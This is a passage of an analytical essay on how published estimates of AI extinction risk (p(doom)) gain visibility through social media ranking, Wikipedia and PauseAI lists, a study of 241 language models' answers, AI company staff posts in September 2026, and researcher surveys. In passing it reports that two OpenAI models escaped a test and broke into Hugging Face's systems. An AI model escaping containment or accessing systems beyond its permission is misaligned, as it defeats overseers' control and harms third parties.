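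The way the researchers chose the two groups probably explains part of the gap. They picked the scientists for their citations, but took the contrarians from sources such as a website that profiles them and the speaker lists of sceptics' conferences. Those sources favour people with a public profile, who tend to appear in more articles. A count of appearances also treats an article that debunks someone the same as one that admires them. The result is still useful evidence that people can be very visible without much scientific authority, but 49% is a poor estimate of how much the media favour contrarians in general.

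In the other dispute, greater visibility went to the side closer to mainstream public health. The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 argued that people at low risk from COVID-19 should resume normal life while society protected the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum, published in reply, called this dangerous. John Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories for COVID-19 strategy*, compared their key signatories:

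| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most cited scientists in their fields | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account in April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Had more than 50,000 followers in November 2021 | 4 | 13 |

The groups were nearly equal in citations, but the memorandum's signatories were much more prominent on Twitter. Ioannidis suggested that this could have made their position look more dominant among scientists than it was.

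Citations are a rough measure of expertise here, because a highly cited scientist in another field may know little about epidemics. Ioannidis also used the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's followers with their citations and was proposed partly as a joke. Some signatories may have gained followers because the public found their explanations of the pandemic useful. Twitter was only one route to influence, and the declaration's authors also met the US health secretary and received wide press coverage. Ioannidis was not neutral, since he had criticised lockdowns and published research with one of those authors.

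AI differs from both cases because some of its most visible commentators are also among its most accomplished scientists. Hinton and LeCun are both famous for their work on neural networks, so the attention they get partly reflects their knowledge of AI, but neither became famous for forecasting disasters.

### Which estimates probably gain

No study appears to have measured how the number in a p(doom) post affects its reach. Research on politics and other controversies can only suggest which estimates would spread furthest. Very high numbers and flat dismissals probably spread further than "about 3%, very unsure", which gives people little to argue with and is hard to turn into a headline. Famous people reach more readers whatever number they give, because they start with more followers and larger accounts are more likely to quote them.

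Someone who puts the probability of AI doom at 3% could get more attention by confidently attacking people who say 60% than by admitting doubt about their own estimate. Readers would then see the low number but not the uncertainty behind it. Feed ranking would make experts seem more confident than they are, even if it didn't change the average estimate readers see.

Some of X's recent rules could reduce the advantage of provocative posts. Mick reports that X now labels posts written to attract replies and may ignore predicted replies when scoring them, though one of the relevant switches isn't in the public code. Posts that X labels as insulting no longer appear in the For You feeds of people who don't follow the poster. X has also written a rule, so far switched off, that would cut a post's score for non-followers by 70% if it gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this pattern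 "negativity" in its code. A post with a frightening p(doom) could trigger the rule if many people repost it without liking it.

Researchers could test these ideas with public view counts, such as those on the September 2026 posts by AI company staff. A fair test would need low and uncertain estimates as well as high ones, including those that hardly anyone saw. It would also have to separate the effect of the number from that of its author, perhaps by comparing each post's views with the author's usual views. Even then, someone who posts 60% may write more vividly than someone who posts 3%. X could better isolate the number's effect by showing randomly chosen readers the same post with different numbers, but the author would have to agree to publish estimates they didn't believe. A simulated feed with fictional experts would avoid that problem, but it would leave out the effect of the real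 authors' fame.

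## Lists, news stories and language models that repeat the estimates

A post giving a probability of AI doom usually disappears from people's feeds within days, but the estimate can stay in view for years once somebody adds it to a list. Journalists take numbers from these lists, people who compile them copy from one another, and language models are probably trained on the posts, lists and news stories.

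### Three lists and their rules

Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates had 39 entries in a version from about the start of November 2026. The article gives no rule for who qualifies. Most entries are from AI researchers or technology founders, but the table also includes two journalists, two philosophers, a live streamer and Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The table reports ranges in full, and nine entries have no date. Footnotes explain what some people meant. For example, Evan Hubinger's figure covers the next decade, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. Both are in the same column as figures with no time limit or condition.

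People who decline to give a number are mostly left out, but not consistently. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are listed as ">0%". Lila Ibrahim, who told Fortune that the risk was "not zero", isn't listed.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, publishes a ranked *List of p(doom) values*. In May 2026 it contained 22 people, four groups from surveys and five familiar dangers, such as Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest. One of the 22 is PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, who gives a 60% chance of avoiding doom, largely because "we can pause". PauseAI links each figure to its source and warns that definitions differ, but doesn't date individual estimates. Two people who gave ranges of 10% to 90% appear next to people at 50%, so PauseAI seems to rank ranges by their midpoints. Nobody is listed as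 having refused to answer.

The page ends by urging readers to join the campaign. A campaigner has little reason to look for obscure sceptics, though that doesn't make the page's numbers wrong. A French version from Pause IA is titled *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists"), but it includes Khan, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart, sorts people by their reasoning as well as their numbers. William Leiss and Richard Smith made it to accompany their book on AI and human extinction. Its four groups range from those who think external controls on AI are enough to those who think nobody can solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The grouping could separate two people who both say 20% for opposite reasons, but it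 depends on Leiss and Smith interpreting each person's views correctly.

Leiss and Smith drew on interviews, surveys, social media and other public statements, without giving a rule for whom to include. They show ranges where people gave them and advise caution in comparing figures. They mark people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest, but not people who raise money by warning about AI, which was the conflict Tim Tyler complained about in 2010. Their axis runs from 0% to 100%, so they can't place anyone who won't give a number.

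### What the median depends on

Wikipedia doesn't calculate an average for its table, but readers can easily do so. To get a median, they first have to decide what to do with entries that aren't single numbers. One reasonable approach is to use the midpoint of each range, count ">80%" as 80% and "<1%" as 1%, use Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10–20%, and leave out Altman and Hassabis. The median of the remaining 37 entries is then 20%, and the mean is 36%. Other choices give quite different medians:

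| Treatment of the table | Entries | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of each range | 37 | 20% |
| Low end of each range | 37 | 10% |
| High end of each range | 37 | 25% |
| Only estimates from 2025 or later | 14 | 15% |
| Without three borrowed or doubtful figures | 34 | 24% |
| Hinton's independent impression (over 50%) instead of his 10–20% | 37 | 27.5% |
| Without eight people from outside AI and computing | 29 | 50% |

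The last row changes the most. The eight people removed are the two philosophers, the two journalists, the live streamer, Khan, the statistician Nate Silver and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. All of them are at 15% or below, so removing them leaves a much more worried group. The median jumps especially far because no midpoint lies between 27.5% and 50%. If Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who gives 70%, also counts as an outsider, the median falls back to 39%. Either choice is defensible if the aim is to find out what AI experts think.

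Including Altman and Hassabis would also change the original median, lowering it to 17.5% if both privately have very low estimates or raising it to 27.5% if both have very high ones.

The three doubtful figures are attributed to Holden Karnofsky, Musk and Yann LeCun. In 2022 Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, wrote that if powerful AI arrived soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He didn't give that range as his own estimate, and its midpoint of 50% has no basis in what he wrote.

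Musk took his estimate from Hinton. According to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* (April 2024), Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton on "about 10% or 20% or something like that". The table counts this as a second estimate. Hinton's 10–20% already allows for other people's opinions, so the two entries are less independent than they seem.

LeCun's entry, below 0.01%, comes from the same story, which doesn't include when or where he gave that figure. It adds that he considers AI doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. PauseAI's list makes the same comparison and describes p(doom) in similar terms, so the journalist may have used it. TechRadar then told readers that "no one else is even close to being so optimistic", but the software engineer Grady Booch had given a figure of about 0% four months earlier, comparing doom to all the oxygen in a room moving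 to one corner. Booch wasn't on PauseAI's list, so if the journalist relied on it, the omission led to a false claim about everyone else's views.

### Old numbers with new dates

The table dates Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% to May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the source. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave the estimate in an interview published in 2011. Asked about the consequences of "badly done AI", he said the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. The table omits the condition and presents his answer as his overall p(doom). Because the estimate dates from 2011, the row for recent estimates leaves him out.

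Toby Ord's 10% has a similar problem. The table dates it to 2023, when a news story repeated it, but it comes from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, according to a list by AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's surveys of researchers. That list records the exact event each estimate refers to. It also includes a second estimate from Ord, a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control of its future if something more intelligent than us appears this century.

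A person can move on PauseAI's list without any sign that they changed their mind. In an early version, PauseAI placed Paul Christiano between Khan and Musk, with a note that his estimate of cumulative risk rose to 50% at human-level AI. By November 2024, PauseAI had moved him up to join the people at 50% and removed the note. The compilers seem to have chosen a different one of his several figures. That version also said that Hinton had "recently" called a good outcome "kinda 50-50". The word "recently" was still there 18 months later, when the list also still described Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission.

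Christiano's 50% figure was still being repeated after he had corrected it. On 3 May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his remark on a podcast that there was perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. He had published his separate probabilities six days earlier. Wikipedia's table still lists 50%, though a footnote now gives the breakdown.

Scott Alexander also listed his views after someone misinterpreted them. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way. The total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. Someone compiling a list could justify either 20% or 44%, depending on how they define doom.

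Some people announce that they have changed their minds. Wikipedia's footnote for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, records a rise in his estimate from about 20% to over 80% in two years. David Dalrymple, who until recently ran a British government programme on safe AI, discussed lowering his estimate to 5% in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from July 2026. He isn't in the table. If compilers notice rises more often than falls, a list can become biased even if every entry was once accurate, but two cases can't show that they do.

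Compilers can avoid many of these problems. Globaia's *How It Could Go* removes figures that its compilers couldn't trace to the person's own words. It marks revised estimates, uses different symbols for four meanings of doom, and has a separate band for people who have spoken about the risk without giving a number. The band makes it easier to see who hasn't given an estimate, at least among people who are already prominent.

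### How the same people get asked again

In 2026 a developer announced a search tool that covered 392 podcast episodes, and advertised the range of p(doom) estimates in them as "10 to 99%". Readers objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom), tend to have higher estimates than people who don't. The developer agreed that the shows mostly featured people who already took alignment seriously. LeCun, Andrew Ng and others who reject how the question is framed rarely appeared, and when they did, they usually challenged the framing instead of giving a number.

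The developer still considered the range an honest description of the podcasts, but accepted that it implied a complete range of opinion. The announcement had also described the philosopher William MacAskill's 10–20% as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles". The developer called that line sloppy, though it was based on MacAskill's own wording on a podcast. The developer also asked readers to suggest episodes with guests whose estimates were below 5%.

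The announcement also wrongly attributed an estimate of about 10% to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to El Cronista, the 10% came from the interviewer, Lex Fridman, and Pichai gave no figure. Wikipedia's table correctly credits Fridman. The announcement put Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at around 20%, while Wikipedia lists him at 70–80%. Listening to the original recordings in a searchable collection is a good way to check such claims.

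Interviewers have good reasons to invite people with striking views. Business Insider reported that Fridman considered it important to talk to people whose estimates were much higher than researchers' typical 5%, and that he had interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who put the probability of doom at 99.9% over the next hundred years. Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates has a regular segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?" (for example, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*). Four entries in Wikipedia's table come from this show, with estimates of 5%, 12%, 85% and 85%. Shapira's guests are not all pessimists, but experts who have never been on the show have one fewer way to get into the table.

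Journalists can ask people known for their own estimates to comment on someone else's. After Musk gave his estimate of 10–20%, Business Insider asked Yampolskiy about it, and he called it "a bit too conservative". Yampolskiy had posted an estimate of 99.999999% in March 2024, with a link to PauseAI's list. TechRadar put that figure under its headline and directed readers to a list of other people's estimates. Windows Central later wrote that "multiple reports suggest" a 99.999999% probability that AI could end humanity, but those reports were all repeating Yampolskiy's estimate.

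Yampolskiy's estimate appears as 99.9%, 99.99% (in Axios) and 99.999999%. These figures look nearly identical on a chart, but the lowest implies a one in 1,000 chance of survival and the highest one in 100 million, which is 100,000 times smaller.

Experts also use each other's estimates as evidence. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints a 2025 statement in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, pointed out that even the chief executives in the race to build powerful AI accept a significant probability of extinction. This is a fair point, but if Russell's readers raise their estimates because of it, a later list that includes those readers will include the chief executives' opinions again under the readers' names.

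This repetition makes new reporting less informative than it looks. In the first invented population, the experts' mean credence was 8.2%, while those who posted averaged 24.1%. If journalists then wrote 100 stories, each quoting one expert, and chose 90 of the experts from those who had already posted and ten at random from the whole population, the average estimate in the stories would be about 22.5%. Readers might think they had seen 100 fresh opinions, but that average would be only slightly closer to the population mean than the average among those who had posted.

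Asking experts for a yes or no instead of a probability can bring in other people. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* opens with Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, then reports the answers of five experts, three of whom said no. Five people are too few to represent a profession, and the editors chose them. A compiler can't record a plain "no" as a percentage, so Hinton's estimate is much more likely than those three answers to appear in the next list.

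### What 241 language models answered

Language models may repeat estimates even to people who have never seen a list. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, tested how much the models agree. Using a question from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, he asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

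Kauk ran the test on 6 November 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The models couldn't search the web. Each had to state a probability, a range it was 90% confident in, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk asked every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a problem before answering. In total he made 3,330 requests, for about $35, and 3,220 of them produced valid answers. He compared the models' average answers at their default settings with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question:

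| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median estimate is higher than the researchers' but their mean is lower, so which group seems more worried depends on the average used. The difference in spread is much clearer, with the models' estimates varying less. A small part of this difference comes from the method, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model while each researcher answered once. A single model's answers varied quite a lot between runs. A rough calculation from his reliability figures suggests that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

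Estimates varied less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released from then on. Newer models didn't give higher estimates, but more expensive ones did. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) More reasoning hardly changed the estimate, though it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. At default settings, 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and 10% gave competition between developers.

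It would be a mistake to treat this as 241 experts agreeing on 10%. The models learned from much of the same text, and many came from the same companies. If any two estimates have errors with correlation *r*, then *n* of them are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth only two, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth about ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, since nobody knows the true risk. If an error in their shared training text raised every model's answer by five points, the models would still agree with each other perfectly well. Kauk warns that chatbots may convey a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among humans.

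Kauk also considers whether the estimates could reflect information the models have about their own abilities. Earlier research found that language models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe some habits they acquired in training. If this self-knowledge grows with capability, it could explain why more expensive models give higher estimates. But price is only a rough proxy for capability, and the results also fit another explanation, that newer models may agree more because they share more training data.

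The study can't show that posted estimates caused the models' answers. In 18% of valid answers, the explanation contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". Such a word doesn't prove that the model's number came from a published estimate, and a model could have learned from published estimates without mentioning them. The training text may also have included the survey question and its results, along with books and articles that discuss the danger without giving numbers. Developers then train models to answer in particular ways, which could favour moderate numbers on a controversial subject.

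The models' 10% lies between the researchers' median and mean, and it is half the median of Wikipedia's table when each range is counted at its midpoint. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply copy the lists, but later training could have lowered a number they had learned there. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes those estimates, and then ask both the same question.

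## The posts by AI company staff in September 2026

Most p(doom) lists have grown over years, but in September 2026 employees of several AI companies posted about human extinction within a day of one another. It is therefore possible to compare who gave a number, who didn't and how many people saw each post.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In his first post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the third he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

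Eighty-three minutes later, Evan Hubinger quoted the third post, agreed with it and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Other staff at Anthropic and OpenAI backed Coxon over the following day. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

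### Who gave a number

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced several of the posts on 10 September, with their view counts at the time. The table adds people whom other outlets quoted, including two critics.

| Person | Employer and role | Position on extinction | Views, with date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, leads Alignment Science | Over 10% within the next decade | 40.2 million (10 September) |
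| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic until 8 September, pretraining | Agreed there was a danger, no number | First post: 169 million (13 September); third post: 24.1 million (10 September) |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic, leads an oversight research team | Agreed, no number | – |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety researcher | Agreed, no number | – |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, technical staff | Agreed, no number | 2.01 million (10 September) |
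| Drake Thomas | Anthropic, technical staff | Agreed, no number | 1.01 million (10 September) |
| Julie Steele | OpenAI, safety team | Wanted the industry to slow down, no number | – |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | Didn't know | 506,000 (10 September) |
| Gary Marcus | AI researcher and critic of the industry | Knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone | – |
| Emil Michael | US Defense Department, chief technology officer | Dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" | – |

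*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Benton's view, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports the views of Steele, Marcus and Michael.

Among the company staff in the table, only Hubinger gave a number. The other figures Axios reported that week were older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A reader who saw these figures together might have thought many employees had just revealed their estimates.

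Hubinger's number also changed as people repeated it. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported in CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he believed the chance was *under* 10%. In a summary, paddo wrote "over 10% this decade", although Hubinger had said "within the next decade". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining the power that would make it so dangerous, so his estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

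Wolfe wrote that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but that he wasn't a sceptic. He called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. Zeteo included him in a list of nine experts warning that AI could kill us all very soon. Employees who were calm about AI wouldn't fit a list with that title, so the list can't be used to estimate how many there are.

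Neither of the critics in the table works for a company that builds leading AI models. The clearest opposition from inside such a company came six weeks earlier, from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees had signed an open letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Zuckerberg replied that predicting doom and centralising control were more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the letter.

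Other experts questioned what recent events showed but did not rule out extinction. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Scientific American that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, but he wouldn't predict the future (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

### How many people saw each post

Coxon's first post had over 110 million views on 9 September, according to Axios, and over 150 million the next day, according to Forlini (2026). It had reached 169 million by 13 September and was at about that number two days later, when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. About two thirds of the views therefore came in roughly the first day.

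A post's popularity is weak evidence of how many people in the industry agree with it. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days. Coxon's post got 28 times as many views as Leike's, but that clearly doesn't mean 28 times as many researchers were worried.

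Commentators explain the difference in several ways. paddo credits the colleagues who publicly confirmed what Coxon had said. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered, because opposition to data centres had already made Americans suspicious of the industry. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier AI incidents and breakthroughs had made people more attentive, and that Coxon's side had also arranged publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Lambert believes nobody expected the thread to spread so far.

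All of these explanations could be right, and none requires fear of extinction to have become more common among staff.

Views were also uneven among the people who replied. On 10 September, the posts by Hubinger, Wang, Thomas and Wolfe had 43.7 million views in total. Hubinger's post, the only one with a number, had 92% of them, 79 times as many as Wolfe's.

The number may not have caused that difference. Hubinger led a safety team at the company Coxon had just left, posted more than three hours before Wolfe, and quoted Coxon directly, while Wolfe quoted Hubinger. Wang didn't give a number either, but Wang's post had four times as many views as Wolfe's.

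The posts that more people saw didn't get more reactions per view:

| Post | Views on 10 September | Likes per 1,000 views | Replies per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 40.2 million | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Wang | 2.01 million | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| Thomas | 1.01 million | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Wolfe | 506,000 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Hubinger's post had the lowest rates of both likes and replies. These low rates don't rule out the idea that alarming estimates spread because they provoke more reactions. Reaction rates usually fall as a post spreads beyond the people most interested in it, and X's ranking would have depended on predictions made during that spread, not on the final totals.

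Sceptical replies to Coxon could get far fewer views than the original post. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". His reply was partly wrong, since Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and in the industry for about three years. It had 20,300 views when Osterhout reproduced it, about one for every 8,000 views of Coxon's first post, though replies normally reach fewer people than the posts they answer.

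### How many employees stayed silent

Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, an unofficial source. Five of the people in the table were current Anthropic employees, or about one in a thousand of its staff. Others surely posted too, but even if 100 employees did, 98% of the company would not have posted. Many of the 5,000 are probably not researchers. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers and all 100 people who posted were among them, 90% of the researchers would still not have posted.

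The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives a broader picture. Employees published it about a week after news that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI's abilities growing beyond our power to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development.

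The number of signers grew quickly at first, from 1,134 on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to over 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Gold and colleagues put it at nearly 1,400 when Coxon resigned. Signers included Amodei, Zhao, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

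If all 1,400 signers had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about 28% of its staff. They came from several companies that together employ many more people, so the overall share who signed must be lower. The share who were worried could have been higher than 28%, because some people may have agreed with the letter but missed it, and others may have considered it too weak.

Signing didn't require a p(doom) or a belief that extinction was likely. People with credences of 2% and 60% could both want the option of slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had talked to didn't want a pause. Signers' published reasons also varied. Dawn Song discussed cyberattacks, while Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest.

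The letter is better evidence of widespread concern than the September posts because far more people signed it. But the companies' positions could have influenced who signed. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's official accounts both expressed support. Employees therefore took little risk with their employers by signing, and some may have signed partly because their bosses had.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

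Some critics suspected that Anthropic was using fear to sell itself. The company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, and strict regulation could protect large companies from smaller competitors.

Coxon had less to gain financially than most. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, so he had no reason to inflate the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, however. Drake Thomas, who was still at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all of his equity to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Unlike Coxon, Thomas had only said he would give up his equity.

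The beliefs are also older than the companies' products. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has published papers on the danger since at least 2008. Before the September posts, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He conceded that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

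If Anthropic wanted talk of extinction to attract investors, it could have given the subject a prominent place in the prospectus it filed in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about serious risks, so if Anthropic kept this warning short, it probably didn't think talk of extinction would help sell shares. But Mowshowitz is very worried about AI and might consider almost any treatment too brief. A company could also use fear to get public attention while reassuring investors.

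Marketing is a weak explanation for the staff posts because they also caused Anthropic trouble. The Next Web reports that David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called for the listing to be paused while Coxon's claims were investigated. The company might still have benefited from some of the attention, but that wouldn't make its employees insincere.

### A hidden majority or a vocal minority

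If the posters were sincere, they could have been the first of a frightened majority to speak up, or a small group that one viral thread made famous. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding a view see others express it, decide it is safe to do the same, and so encourage still more people.

A cascade can happen whether or not most people hold the view. Imagine two companies with 1,000 employees each. At one, 600 are seriously worried about extinction, and at the other only 100 are. At each company, one worried person will post even if nobody else does, a second will post once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the twentieth. Everyone else stays silent. Both companies go from no posts to 20 in a day, although one has six times as many worried employees. If the first person at each company had kept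 quiet, nobody at either would have posted.

The evidence for a hidden majority comes mainly from what employees say about each other. Wang, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called the fear a common sentiment among her peers. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe this about what they are building. Axios reported that its journalists had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened.

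These accounts support each other, but they may come from overlapping circles. Safety researchers mostly know other safety researchers, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Wang, Hubinger and Marks didn't cite a poll of staff in their posts. Goedecke's essay helps even less in judging how common the belief is, because a footnote defines "AI researcher" as someone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone, which excludes researchers who don't think so.

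Outside observers are more cautious about the numbers. Lambert, who thinks the companies' culture distorts their employees' judgement, still describes those who share Coxon's views as a substantial group. Marcus considers the extinction scenario absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he accepts that Coxon was in a position to describe common, though presumably not universal, thinking at the two companies. It is hard to dismiss the posters as a few eccentrics when a critic of the prediction accepts that the belief is common.

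The posts show that some senior safety staff seriously fear extinction, and that at least one puts the probability above 10% within a decade. They can't show whether 15% or 60% of employees agree. People who aren't worried had little reason to post, and any at Anthropic who did so after 13 September would have been publicly disagreeing with the chief executive.

Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private suggests that their public statements understate their concern. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If both are right, executives are more worried than they sound, but also more worried than the rest of the staff. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are senior, and 60% of them seriously fear extinction, compared with 25% of the other 800. Someone who had honest private conversations with every senior employee would think most of the company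 shared this fear, when only 320 employees, or 32%, do.

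## What surveys of AI researchers show by comparison

People who survey AI researchers start with a list of names, so they know how many did not respond. The largest survey to ask for a probability of doom seems to be the one Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. Its answers were two years old when they published the final version.

### Four questions about extinction

Nearly all of the 2,778 respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question was more direct, and each person received one of three versions at random.

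| Event | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

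The means differ more than the medians. The mean was 9% when respondents divided 100% between five outcomes and 16.2% when they answered the general question in the second row, although everyone came from the same pool. The format may explain this, because people who also have to assign probability to four other outcomes have less left for the worst one. The mean of 16.2% is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

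Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should be less likely than extinction from AI in general. Researchers asked about loss of control nevertheless gave higher answers. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be due to chance, but naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Two researchers with the same beliefs could therefore give different impressions, one by posting that AI will probably go well and the other by posting a 5% risk of extinction.

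### The 85% who didn't answer

Non-response bias is the error in a survey that arises when people who decline differ from those who answer. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues could reach responded, so the bias could in principle be very large. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone reached would be 7% if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, and 92% if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling out less extreme possibilities takes some evidence about the nonrespondents.

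Even a mild response bias could move the median. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave the worst one a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, only half of all researchers would hold it. If they were any more likely to respond than that, the true median would be below 5%, though perhaps only slightly.

Grace and colleagues tried to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Their invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. They tested a $50 payment on a small group, found that it substantially raised the response rate, and then offered it to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. A payment gives people a reason to answer even if the subject bores them, though $50 may mean little to a well-paid researcher at an AI company.

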